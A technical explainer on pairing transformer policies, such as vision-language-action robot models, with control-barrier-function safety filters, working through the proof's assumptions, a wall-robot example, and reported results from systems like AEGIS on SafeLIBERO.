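# Combining transformers with formally verified safe controllers: when the safety proof survives

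## The safety proof and what it assumes

A formally verified safe controller is software that steers a machine, or another program, and comes with a mathematical proof that the system it steers stays out of certain bad states. Control engineers have built such controllers for applications including adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, quadrotors and walking robots. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) reviews the theory and several of these applications. A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's language models and many recent robot policies. It can turn a camera image or a written instruction into an action, which a classical controller cannot do, but it has no comparable proof.

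The controller's safety proof holds only if its assumptions are true. Combining the controller with a transformer can make one of those assumptions false, even if the controller's code doesn't change.

### Plants, safe sets and invariance

The system being controlled is called the *plant*. Its *state* is the list of numbers from which a model predicts what the plant does next, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The controller maps the state to an action, the plant responds, and the loop repeats. The proof uses a mathematical model, usually a differential equation, in place of the real plant.

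The plant in the running example is a robot x metres from a wall. It approaches the wall at a commanded speed of u metres per second, so x changes at the rate −u. The specification is that the robot must always stay at least one metre from the wall.

The proof represents this kind of specification as a function h of the state. The *safe set* contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary contains the states with h(x) = 0. For the robot, h(x) = x − 1. The proof must establish *forward invariance*, which means that a system that starts in the safe set stays in it for all later time.

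Invariance requires more than satisfying a constraint now. A car moving fast on a slippery road may still be clear of the obstacle ahead but unable to brake in time to avoid it. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) call such states irrecoverable in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*. For this reason, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) base their account of safety in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* on control invariance, which requires every state in a set to have at least one permitted action that keeps the system in that set.

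Here, "safe" means that bad events never happen. Leslie Lamport introduced this meaning in 1977 for computer programs, distinguishing safety from liveness, which requires that good events eventually happen. A robot that never leaves its charging dock is safe in this sense, so none of the proofs below is evidence that a robot gets its work done.

### The barrier condition

Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease anywhere on the boundary, provided that the gradient of h is not zero there. For the wall robot this means u ≤ 0 at x = 1, with no restriction anywhere else. A controller that follows only this rule may drive at 3 m/s up to the line and must then stop instantly. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues point out that control laws of this type are discontinuous and may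 chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the edge. Some earlier barrier methods forbade h to decrease at all, which would prevent the robot from ever approaching the wall.

A control barrier function (CBF) lies between the two. It allows h to fall, but at a rate that tightens to zero at the edge of the safe set:

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the simplest choice, α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0, for all its filters.

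For the robot, ḣ = −u. With γ = 0.5 per second the condition becomes −u ≥ −0.5(x − 1), or

u ≤ 0.5(x − 1).

At x = 5 the limit is 2 m/s. If a planner proposes 3 m/s, a *safety filter* cuts the command to 2 m/s. Without the filter, the robot would drive at 3 m/s and cross the one-metre line after 1.33 seconds. If it always drives at the limit, its margin x − 1 shrinks as 4e^(−0.5t), to 1.47 m after two seconds and about 3 cm after ten, but never reaches zero.

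The general version needs a little more notation. Let x now stand for the whole state, and let the plant obey ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state drifts without control and g how the control pushes it. The function h is a CBF on a region D around the safe set if at every state in D some available action u satisfies

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is ḣ written out. Because u enters it linearly, finding the allowed action nearest to a proposed action is a small quadratic program (QP). With one constraint and no actuator limits, the QP has a closed-form solution. For the wall robot, the solution is the smaller of the proposed action and 0.5(x − 1).

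### The theorem and its hypotheses

Ames and colleagues give the main theorem in their 2019 review. If h is a CBF on D and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, then any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the inequality at every state makes the safe set forward invariant. This follows from a comparison argument. With α(h) = γh, the inequality implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative.

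The theorem fits in two lines, but a working system has to satisfy all of the following.

1. The model is known and affine in the control. The filter computes ḣ from f and g, so a wrong model produces a wrong limit. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, accordingly speak of "strong assumptions on the accuracy of the dynamics model". Affinity matters mostly for computation, since without it the constraint is no longer linear in u and the filter may face a harder, nonconvex problem.

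2. The controller receives the exact state. If the robot's range sensor reads 0.2 m too long, the filter will let the robot creep to 0.8 m from the wall while the inequality holds at every instant on the numbers the filter receives.

3. The start is safe, meaning h(x(0)) ≥ 0.

4. A safe action is always available. The wall robot can stop, and u = 0 satisfies the condition whenever x ≥ 1. Suppose, however, that its motors cannot turn slower than 0.2 m/s. Below x = 1.4 the limit is under 0.2, no available command meets it, and h is no longer a CBF for this robot. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, build the restriction into the definition by letting u range only over a given input set.

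5. The controller is Lipschitz. A Lipschitz bound limits how far a function's output can move per unit of change in its input; the robot's speed limit moves by 0.5 m/s per metre. Together with a Lipschitz model, this guarantees that the differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting state, so that there is a definite trajectory for the theorem to describe.

6. Enforcement is continuous. The inequality must hold at every instant and for the action that the plant actually undergoes.

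7. The function h is continuously differentiable, with a non-zero gradient wherever h = 0. For h = x − 1 the slope is 1 everywhere.

The notation makes the exact-state and continuous-enforcement hypotheses easy to overlook. Writing the controller as u(x) assumes that it receives the true x, and an inequality on ḣ must hold at every instant. Digital controllers do not enforce the inequality continuously. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) describes the usual practice of solving the QP at the start of each time step and holding the answer until the next. At x = 5, a command of 2 m/s held for 0.1 seconds carries the robot to 4.8 m, where the limit is 1.9 m/s, so the condition fails slightly but the margin stays large. If the same command is held for three seconds, the robot hits the wall after 2.5 seconds.

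Schoellig and colleagues state a discrete-time condition for this case as h(xₖ₊₁) − h(xₖ) ≥ −α(h(xₖ)) with α(r) ≤ r. For the wall robot, requiring α(r) ≤ r limits the time step to two seconds. The discrete condition guarantees safety only at the sampling instants, so safety between them must be shown separately.

The Lipschitz hypothesis can be relaxed somewhat, which matters for neural networks. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires only a continuous controller, but the barrier condition must also hold in a neighbourhood outside the safe set. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Online Safety Critical Control* (2022) allows control laws that jump in time, as long as they are piecewise continuous in time and locally Lipschitz in the state. If a network updates its proposal ten times a second and holds it constant in between, the proposal can fit that form. The QP does not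 automatically produce a Lipschitz control law, but *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which it does.

A small violation of a hypothesis does not necessarily cause a collision. If the condition also holds outside the safe set, the set attracts nearby states. For example, if a disturbance pushes a robot to x = 0.8, the condition requires u ≤ −0.1, so the robot must back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. Under a persistent disturbance, a somewhat larger set can remain invariant instead of the original one. Robust versions of the theorem include a bound on the disturbance in the condition itself. This replaces an exact hypothesis with a bounded one, but someone must then establish the bound.

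### Constraints that the control reaches late

The wall robot's command u appears in the first derivative of h. In most machines, however, a motor changes the speed, and the speed changes the distance. If the robot approaches the wall at speed v and the command is its acceleration a, the derivative of h = x − 1 is −v. This doesn't contain a, so the filter cannot use the barrier condition to choose a command. Xiao and Belta illustrate the problem with a car that must keep a fixed distance behind another. The *relative degree* of a constraint is the number of times h must be differentiated before the control appears, which is two for both the accelerating robot and the car.

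Their higher-order CBF handles this with a chain of functions. For relative degree two, set ψ₀ = h and ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + α₁(ψ₀), and require ψ̇₁ + α₂(ψ₁) ≥ 0. If both α functions multiply by 0.5, then ψ₁ = 0.5(x − 1) − v, so the old speed limit has become a second quantity to keep non-negative. The requirement on the command works out as a ≤ 0.25(x − 1) − v. At 5 m and 2 m/s the robot must brake at 1 m/s² or harder. (The exponential CBFs in the 2019 review by Ames and colleagues are the special case in which every α is linear.)

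The safe-start hypothesis becomes stricter, because the system must begin in every nested set. A robot at 5 m moving at 3 m/s has h = 4 but ψ₁ = −1, so the theorem does not cover it. Raising the first rate from 0.5 to 1 would admit this start, but the filter would then require immediate braking at 2.5 m/s². If the brakes can manage only 1 m/s², no choice of rates can keep the robot safe, because it needs 4.5 m to stop and has only 4 m before the line.

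With limited actuators, the safe set must therefore be smaller. Ames and colleagues construct one from a backup manoeuvre. They assign each state the lowest margin the system would reach if it started the manoeuvre there. For the robot with weak brakes, this gives h = x − 1 − v²/2, which is negative exactly when full braking can no longer stop the robot in time. Under mild conditions, the resulting function is a valid CBF, and the manoeuvre provides the action that must always be available.

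### What a transformer computes

A transformer turns each token in a sequence into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The tokens may represent pieces of text, patches of an image or past sensor readings. Within each layer, attention mixes information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector, scores each position's query against the keys of the other positions, and sums the values using the scores as weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Standard attention uses a softmax to make the weights non-negative and sum to one, so the result is a weighted average of the value vectors. Linear attention omits the softmax, which allows a fixed-size memory matrix to store information from past tokens.

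Training adjusts the numbers inside all these maps until their outputs fit many examples. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large transformer trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Given a view of the wall and the instruction to inspect it, a VLA might well output 3 m/s at a distance of 5 m. Ordinary training does not check a barrier condition.

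Language models have other traits that are hard to reconcile with the hypotheses above. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, observe that identical prompts can yield different outputs, that the outputs come from a discrete set of tokens, and that inference takes long enough to act as a delay in the control loop. They recommend using the model as a slow supervisor, called every few seconds or minutes, above a fast inner loop that the certificate covers.

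### Contracts and the four placements

A combined system is easier to judge if we write each component's obligations as a *contract*, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses contracts to stack safety checks for language-model agents, requiring each layer's guarantee to imply the next layer's assumption. For a safe controller, the assumptions are the seven hypotheses and the guarantee is that h stays non-negative. The proof still holds after a new component is added if that component breaks none of the proof's assumptions. Otherwise, the engineer has to restore the broken assumption or prove a theorem with a weaker one.

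A transformer can enter the loop in four places.

The transformer may *propose actions*, which a safety filter then passes or corrects. The theorem does not depend on the quality of the proposal, which is why Schoellig and colleagues describe safety filters as independent of the control policy. If the transformer proposes 3 m/s or 300 m/s, the filter sends the wall robot 2 m/s in either case. The only remaining requirements are that the filter has some action to apply when a proposal arrives late or malformed, and that the filtered signal is regular enough for the differential equation to have a solution.

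The transformer may *supply information* that the safe controller uses, such as an estimate of x, the position of an obstacle, or the function h itself. The wiring can look the same as before, with a transformer upstream of a filter, but the transformer's errors can now violate the proof's exact-state hypothesis. If the transformer supplies a wrong distance, the filter enforces a wrong limit. If Du and Chan's supervisor sets only a target for the inner loop, its output is another proposal, but if it can edit the constraints, the safety proof depends on its output. Du and Chan argue that a bounded error in the model's output leads to a bounded disturbance of the plant, but they label this argument "a design template, not a theorem", and it concerns stability, not invariance.

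The transformer may sit *inside the controller*, computing the action that reaches the plant. The theorem allows this, since "any Lipschitz continuous controller" includes neural networks. But someone must then show that the network satisfies the inequality at every state in the safe set, not only at the states in a test set. A single output of 2.1 m/s at x = 5 would violate the premise. Unless a final layer forces the output into the allowed range, the proof must cover a function with perhaps billions of parameters instead of a one-line formula.

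Finally, the learned component may sit *downstream*, where it alters or carries out the safe controller's output. For example, a learned motor policy might convert a speed command into wheel torques, or a network might smooth commands to reduce wear on the gearbox. The theorem is about the action applied to the plant, so if the filter issues 2 m/s and the component after it delivers 2.3 m/s, the condition fails even though the filter worked correctly.

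The transformer's position alone does not determine whether the safety proof survives, since the first two placements are both upstream but affect the proof differently. Evaluating a proposed design requires identifying which of the proof's assumptions each signal from the transformer could make false.

### Three kinds of safety claim

People use "provably safe" for claims of very different strength. The CBF theorem proves safety for a mathematical model, ẋ = −u. The proof covers all of the model's infinitely many trajectories, but it doesn't account for any difference between the model and the real robot.

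A machine-checked proof about code establishes something different, and a system can have either proof without the other. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, confirms that software meets its specification, for example that the filter routine returns the smaller of the proposal and the limit for every pair of valid inputs. This rules out a reversed sign or an overflow, but it doesn't establish that the limit is right or that the wheels stay within it.

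A measured safety rate comes from trials. If a robot completes 1,000 independent runs without a safety violation, we can infer with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%, as long as later runs resemble the tests. Tan and colleagues show that such evidence can fall far short of a certificate, even when it is described in terms of barrier functions. They trained networks to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart and derived a candidate barrier function from each network's estimate of future reward. They prove that the candidate is a valid CBF whenever that estimate is close enough to the optimal one at every state. Training doesn't guarantee this, so they sampled states and counted how often the barrier conditions held. Their most basic network earned an average return of 493, against 500 for the best variant, but its barrier function met the conditions at only about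 48% of the sampled states. Better training choices raised the share considerably, but even 100% would not have proved that the conditions held at the states they didn't sample.

Some guarantees fall between proof and measurement because they cover only averages or probabilities. A common formulation in reinforcement learning, as Schoellig and colleagues explain, limits the expected total cost of violations. Individual runs may exceed that limit, so the formulation gives up strict invariance. The contracts of Bensalem and colleagues are also probabilistic, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. Three layers that each succeed with probability 0.99 therefore all succeed with probability at least 0.97, whether or not their failures are independent. The same arithmetic applies when one layer has been proved safe. Suppose a filter has a flawless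 proof but depends on a camera network whose distance estimates stayed within the proof's tolerance in 99% of test runs. The evidence then supports a safety rate of about 99% under test conditions, and the filter's proof cannot raise it.

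## Filtering the actions a transformer proposes

A system is easiest to certify when the transformer only proposes actions. It can turn the camera image and the instruction into any velocity, because a verified filter sits between the transformer and the motors. The filter's safety proof then covers the combined system without any analysis of the transformer.

### Why the proposal drops out of the proof

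Let p be the proposed action, and let K(x) be the set of available actions that meet the barrier condition at state x. A filter is a function F(x, p) that returns the action applied to the plant. Its safety proof has three steps.

1. For every state x in the safe set and every proposal p, F(x, p) belongs to K(x).
2. The plant receives F(x, p), so ḣ ≥ −α(h) holds at every instant.
3. By the comparison argument in the previous section, h never becomes negative.

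Step 1 holds for every possible p, and the later steps use no other fact about p. For the wall robot, step 1 is the fact that the smaller of p and 0.5(x − 1) never exceeds 0.5(x − 1). This is true of any number p, so the robot would stay outside the one-metre line even if the network had been trained to ram the wall. The proof doesn't depend on the transformer's size, training data, sampling randomness or attention mechanism. Replacing softmax attention with linear attention might change how often the robot completes its task or how long each inference takes, but the proof would stay the same.

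Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, state their safety theorem for any policy. They tested this in simulation on a quadrotor told to fly a vertical loop that would cross a ceiling. When they removed the filter from a policy trained with it, no episode was safe. When they added the filter only after training, every episode was safe, but the quadrotor followed its path 41–45% less accurately because the policy proposed worse actions.

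The filter must handle invalid and late proposals. A failed inference may produce NaN, the floating-point code for "not a number", and an ordinary comparison with NaN returns false. Code of the form "if p exceeds the limit, return the limit, otherwise return p" would therefore pass NaN to the motors. When a proposal is late, the filter can keep the last one and check it again against the current state. Holding each proposal constant between updates also keeps the filtered command regular enough for the theorem. The transformer must have no way to bypass the filter or change x, h or α. The guarantee covers only the property that h encodes, so a filter for distance won't prevent a gripper from crushing a cup.

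### Projection, switching and shields

A filter can enforce step 1 in several ways. *Projection* returns the permitted action nearest to the proposal. If we write the barrier condition as a·u ≥ b, with a = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and b = −α(h(x)) − ∇h(x)·f(x), the solution for a single constraint without actuator limits is

u* = p + max(0, b − a·p) a/‖a‖².

The filter corrects the command only along a, the direction in which the command changes h. Suppose the wall robot can also slide sideways, and the transformer proposes 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. At x = 5, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 2 m/s and keeps the sideways speed at 1 m/s. Projection suits a transformer whose proposals are mostly good, because it intervenes gradually and preserves as much of each proposal as the constraint allows. However, it requires a valid h.

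*Switching* either applies the proposed action unchanged or discards it. A monitor predicts the state the plant would reach by the next check if the action were applied. If a verified backup controller could still keep the plant safe from that state, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Engineers call this runtime assurance. A well-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s to let complex control software run with a simple controller as a safeguard.

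For the wall robot, the backup can be an immediate stop. With a check every 0.1 seconds and a constant proposal of 3 m/s from x = 5, the monitor accepts 13 proposals and the robot reaches 1.1 m after 1.3 seconds. The fourteenth would take it to 0.8 m, so the monitor rejects it and the backup stops the robot. The projection filter with γ = 0.5 needs 7.4 seconds to reach 1.1 m. A larger γ would narrow that gap, but switching would still interfere later and more abruptly than the projection filter. Switching also discards the harmless sideways part of a proposal along with the dangerous part. Its main advantage is that the engineer needs to verify only the backup and the monitor, and the backup can be very simple.

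Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a family of linear controllers as the backup, with a selector that chooses one every few steps. They compute the states the plant can reach under each sequence of choices and keep the sequence with the best lower bound on safety. At run time, the shield intervenes only if the network's next action could take the plant outside both the verified reachable states and the initial states. Because the verification doesn't analyze the neural network, the method worked on benchmarks with more than 800 state dimensions. It requires a plant with linear, possibly time-varying dynamics and bounded noise, and its guarantee is probabilistic and may cover only a fixed number of steps.

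When the transformer chooses from a finite list of actions, a *shield* can delete the forbidden ones before it chooses. Suppose the robot's only commands are 0, 1, 2 and 3 m/s. At 5 m the shield deletes the 3 m/s command, and at 2.5 m, where the limit is 0.75 m/s, it leaves only 0 m/s. In a transformer this takes one operation, which sets the scores of the forbidden actions to minus infinity before the final softmax. Their probabilities become zero, and the relative probabilities of the other actions stay the same.

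For a finite model of the plant, a designer can compute the best possible shield. The designer starts with all states that meet the specification, deletes any state from which every action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the largest invariant set, and the shield permits exactly those actions that are guaranteed to keep the plant in it. This method needs no gradient and no linearity, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for shields that partition the state space at about ten dimensions. For VLAs that emit one token for each direction of movement, the shield has to check the complete action, because whether a sideways token is safe may depend on a forward token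 that the model has not yet produced.

### AEGIS: a barrier filter behind a robot transformer

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, placed a projection filter behind an existing VLA without retraining it. Their system, AEGIS, works as follows.

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image, and names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and two depth cameras turn the region into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the fifth of the points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster.
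3. An optimiser fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. A second ellipsoid stands for the end-effector, the gripper assembly at the tip of the arm.
4. The barrier function h is the signed distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the end-effector's ellipsoid. The controller also moves the point of contact, so the plane can turn as the arm passes the obstacle.
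5. Twenty times a second, a QP finds the velocity nearest to the VLA's proposal that satisfies ḣ ≥ −10h.

The filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 2% of the VLA's inference time. Its theorem states that the end-effector will not collide with the obstacle if the safety assessment is accurate and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the bodies they represent.

For the evaluation, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in which the arm seldom hits anything. They took four tasks from each of four suites and added an obstacle, such as a milk carton or a wine bottle. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle close to the target object and one with it across the arm's path. Each of the resulting 32 scenarios has 50 randomised episodes, for a total of 1,600. An episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves at all, but it doesn't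 end there, so a robot can hit the obstacle and still complete the task. All policies could move the gripper but not rotate it. The baselines were OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, two VLAs without a filter. AEGIS used π0.5 to propose actions.

| Policy | Episodes without collision | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.13% | 22.81% | 323 |
| π0.5 | 18.69% | 50.88% | 278 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.85% | 68.13% | 262 |

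The abstract reports a "59.16% improvement" in obstacle avoidance and a gain of 17.25% in task success. Both figures are differences in percentage points between the last two rows. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 81% to 22%, so collision-free episodes became about four times as frequent. Completed tasks rose by about a third because collisions had been causing failures, for instance when a toppled obstacle landed on the object the robot had to pick up. Neither baseline has any mechanism for avoiding obstacles, so the comparison measures the value of adding this filter. It doesn't show that a barrier function does better than alternatives such as a conventional motion planner.

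The collision rate was 22%, even though the theorem excludes collisions. Hu and colleagues plotted h during representative episodes and found that it stayed positive, as the theorem predicts. But h describes the ellipsoids, and the collisions involved real shapes. They list several causes: the vision-language model names the wrong object, the detector marks the wrong region, or the point filter trims away part of the obstacle. The arm behind the gripper, which has no ellipsoid, can also strike something. Each of these failures either makes a premise of the theorem false, as the wall robot's faulty range sensor did, or falls outside what the theorem guarantees.

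Better identification of obstacles might not remove most of these collisions. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar filter on SafeLIBERO and gave it the obstacle's true outline from the simulator at the start of each episode. With stationary obstacles, the robot still collided in about 21% of episodes on average, ranging from 4% to 36% depending on the suite and the obstacle's position. That average is about as bad as the one for AEGIS, which had to find the obstacle itself, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the implementations differ and Park, Zhang and colleagues counted contact with any object other than the target. Both filters constrained only the end-effector, and an obvious next step is to give every link of the arm its own constraint.

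Separate rates for avoidance and success also don't show how often a robot achieves both in the same episode. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, reran AEGIS with ten episodes per task. It avoided collisions in 64.69% of episodes and completed the task in 62.81%, but did both in only 47.19%. The avoidance rate is 13 percentage points below the original figure, more than sampling error would plausibly explain, and the paper doesn't discuss the difference. The joint rate is the most useful of these numbers for choosing a filter, but the original evaluation doesn't report it.

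### Actuator limits and backup controllers

AEGIS assumes that the end-effector moves at the commanded velocity, so in its model the end-effector can always stop. A machine with momentum can't always stop in time, and near an obstacle its QP may have no solution within the actuator limits. For the robot that brakes at no more than 1 m/s², a backup manoeuvre gave the smaller safe set defined by h = x − 1 − v²/2. Most machines have no such formula, and searching for a valid h over the whole state space becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows.

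A *backup CBF* replaces the formula with a simulation. The designer certifies a small base set, often around an equilibrium, in which a simple controller can keep the plant indefinitely. The filter then simulates a backup policy for T seconds from the current state. It defines h as the smaller of two values, the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and the margin by which the path ends inside the base set. A state with h ≥ 0 has at least one known way to stay safe, and the backup's action always satisfies the filter's constraints. At x = 6 and v = 3, simulated full braking stops the robot at 1.5 m, which leaves a margin of 0.5 m.

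The backup policy can itself be a neural network, and it does not need to be verified. Suppose training produced a poor backup that brakes at only 0.5 m/s². The simulation from x = 6 and v = 3 would hit the wall, so the filter would exclude that state from the safe set. A bad backup makes the set smaller, but the simulated backup still succeeds from every state that remains. Yun and colleagues use this in PS2-RL, their method for provably safe reinforcement learning. They first train the backup with a reward of βᴺ, where β is below one, if it safely reaches the base set in N steps, and zero if it fails. This favours quick and safe recoveries. Then they train a second network for the task with the filter attached.

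For the quadrotor, which has ten state variables, the learned backup could recover from 84% of the task-relevant test states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. The larger safe set let the quadrotor follow its loop more closely, with a position error of 0.59 m instead of 1.34 m. Both versions stayed safe in all 10,000 test episodes. With two walls in addition to the ceiling, the QP had 312 inequalities instead of 110, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. These results come from simulation, and the filter used the simulator's exact dynamics. They confirm the theorem and its implementation, but Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

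Ambadkar and colleagues handle larger systems but rely on a weaker premise. Their method, RAMPS, learns a linear model of the plant from data, zₖ₊₁ = Azₖ + Buₖ + c, and a bound ε on its one-step error. The filter plans up to five steps ahead and tightens each constraint by the worst error that could have accumulated by then. If the wall robot's model could be off by 2 cm per step, the constraint three steps ahead would add 6 cm to the required distance from the wall. When the QP has no solution over any horizon, a backup policy takes over, which happened in fewer than 2% of steps in the locomotion tests.

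On a simulated humanoid with 348 state variables, RAMPS in its best configuration averaged 11 safety violations during training, while three methods that treat safety as a cost had between 172 and 319. The theorem requires a solvable QP at every step and a model error that never exceeds ε, but RAMPS estimates ε from samples. If the error exceeds ε at each step with probability at most δ, the theorem guarantees safety over K steps with probability at least 1 − Kδ. With ε at the 99th percentile and 10,000 samples, the paper's formula gives δ ≈ 0.047, so this lower bound reaches zero by step 22. Even with unlimited data, δ would be 0.01 and the bound would reach zero at step 100. The low violation counts are good evidence that the method works, but they are measured rates, which the previous section distinguished from proofs.

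### Conflicting constraints and soft constraints

Two constraints can each have a valid barrier function and still leave no permitted action together. Suppose a cart behind the wall robot rolls towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, and the robot must keep one metre from it too. With the cart y metres from the wall, the second barrier function is y − x − 1, and its condition with γ = 0.5 is

u ≥ 0.5 − 0.5(y − x − 1).

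At x = 1.4 and y = 2.6, both distances are still acceptable, but the wall condition limits the robot to 0.2 m/s while the cart condition requires at least 0.4 m/s. Adding the two conditions shows that they are compatible only while y ≥ 3, wherever the robot stands. The QP therefore ceases to have a solution one metre before the cart makes it physically impossible to keep both distances. Park, Zhang and colleagues use an emergency stop when their QP has no solution, but that would not help here, because the cart would run into the stationary robot. No filter on the robot alone can solve this problem, so the designer also needs a contract for the cart, for example that it stops at least three metres from the wall.

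When the conflict lies within the robot's control, the remedy is a single safe set for all the constraints. A backup CBF provides one because its simulated path must satisfy every constraint at once. Yun and colleagues redesigned the base set and retrained both networks when they added the two walls, so an operator can't simply switch on a new constraint.

A soft constraint lets the filter break the condition by an amount ξ, the *slack*, but adds a penalty for doing so. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for VLA safety, includes a slack variable in its formulation of the standard action filter. With a slack variable and no other limits, the QP always has a solution. But if the penalty is the square of the slack, the guarantee no longer holds for every proposal. Suppose the wall robot's filter minimises (u − p)² + 9ξ² subject to u ≤ 0.5(x − 1) + ξ. At x = 5, the filter changes a proposal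 of 3 m/s to 2.1 m/s, although 2 m/s would have satisfied the original condition. If the transformer keeps proposing 3 m/s, the robot is still moving at 0.3 m/s when it reaches the one-metre line, and it comes to rest 0.33 m from the wall. If the transformer keeps proposing 30 m/s, the robot hits the wall.

The safety argument thus depends on the size of the proposal again. A penalty proportional to ξ avoids this if its weight is at least twice the largest correction the filter could have to make. The designer must first clip the proposals to a known range to determine that largest correction. With proposals of at most 3 m/s, a weight of 6 is enough for every x ≥ 1. Otherwise, the filter should keep the constraint hard and hand control to a verified backup when the QP fails.

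### How often the filter must run

The two-second limit on the wall robot's time step follows from the way its margin shrinks. If the robot moves at its speed limit and holds each command for Δt seconds, then

xₖ₊₁ − 1 = (1 − 0.5Δt)(xₖ − 1).

The margin stays non-negative exactly when Δt ≤ 2. From x = 5, a two-second hold ends at the line, and a three-second hold would end at x = −1. Slower proposals leave more room. The distance changes at a constant rate between runs, so a robot that is safe at both ends of an interval is also safe during it. Any interval up to two seconds is therefore safe for every sequence of proposals.

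For a general γ the condition is γΔt ≤ 1. A larger γ lets the robot approach faster but requires the filter to run more often. AEGIS uses γ = 10 and runs every 0.05 seconds, so γΔt is 0.5, which would be safe for the wall robot. Machines with more complicated dynamics need an additional bound on how far h can fall between runs, which the sampled-data conditions behind PS2-RL's theorem provide. The issue also appears in experiments. Yun and colleagues also tested model predictive shielding, a switching design that simulates a backup after each proposal, on a simulated vehicle that had to stay in a lane. Under sampled control, it remained safe in 97.8% of episodes, and PS2-RL remained safe in all of them.

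With a transformer in the loop, the filter must run on its own clock. The common mistake is to run it only when a new proposal arrives. If inference takes three seconds, the filter then runs every three seconds, and the wall robot crashes on a command that was safe when the filter issued it. In the arrangement Du and Chan describe for language-model supervisors, the loop holds the model's last output between calls and keeps it if a call fails. An old proposal is harmless as long as the filter checks it against the current state.

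Many VLAs output a *chunk* of several future actions at once. *LIBERO-Safety* describes filtering these actions one at a time as a poor match for such models, and filters the chunk jointly, with a barrier condition on each step. In a demonstration on a real robot, this filter steered the arm around a bottle while the arm continued its task. The constraints for later steps have to use predicted states, so the system should check each action again before the robot executes it.

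The filter's description of the scene can also become outdated. When Park, Zhang and colleagues let obstacles move during the episode, the robot collided in 50–91% of episodes, depending on the suite, with the filter that located its obstacle only at the start. With their own system, which updated every object's position at each step, the robot collided in 14–34%. That system took 49 milliseconds per step, mostly to process images, just within the 50 that a 20 Hz loop allows. Even with current positions, a proof for moving obstacles needs another term for the obstacle's velocity, because h can fall while the robot stands still.

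### Staying safe without finishing the task

A robot that the filter stops in front of an obstacle satisfies the safety theorem while it stands there. Projection is likely to cause this when the proposal points straight at the obstacle, because removing the forbidden component leaves no motion. The transformer may well make the same proposal at the next step, and the filter will remove it again. In the repeat test of AEGIS by Park, Hong and colleagues, 17.5% of episodes had no collisions but ended before the robot completed the task.

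Sometimes the filter gets the robot past the obstacle, but the transformer then fails. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS push the arm unusually high or far to the side, into positions that were rare or absent in the VLA's training data. From there the VLA's actions became erratic and the arm didn't return to its goal. The filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the transformer, but the filter can make the transformer less competent by changing the states it encounters.

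Park, Hong and colleagues address the missing route. Their method adds up the VLA's predicted movements to check whether its path runs through the obstacle. If it does, they generate one path around each side, score both for clearance, progress and length, and add a term to the QP's objective that draws the robot towards the next waypoint. The constraint stays hard, and since step 1 of the proof requires only that the output satisfy it, changing the objective doesn't affect the guarantee. Episodes that were both safe and successful rose only from 47.19% to 49.69%, which is within the sampling error of a test this size.

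Changing the training data may help more. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) kept the number of demonstrations fixed but had the demonstrators complete the task along curved paths and paths offset to the left or right. A VLA trained on these has seen more of the states a filter might push it into. In tests on a real robot arm with obstacles in its path, 90% of runs were safe and successful in the best case, compared with 0% for VLAs trained only on the usual paths. The paper also includes a proof that added demonstrations bring the training data closer to what the robot encounters under the filter, if the new demonstrations are closer to it than the old ones. Nobody can check that condition before deployment, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

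None of these remedies guarantees task completion. Xiong and Jagannathan explicitly separate that goal from safety. Their shield enforces safety, while training rewards the network for keeping quantities such as the robot's speed above a threshold. A proof that the robot eventually arrives would need assumptions about the transformer's proposals. The filter's safety proof is so general because it makes no such assumptions.

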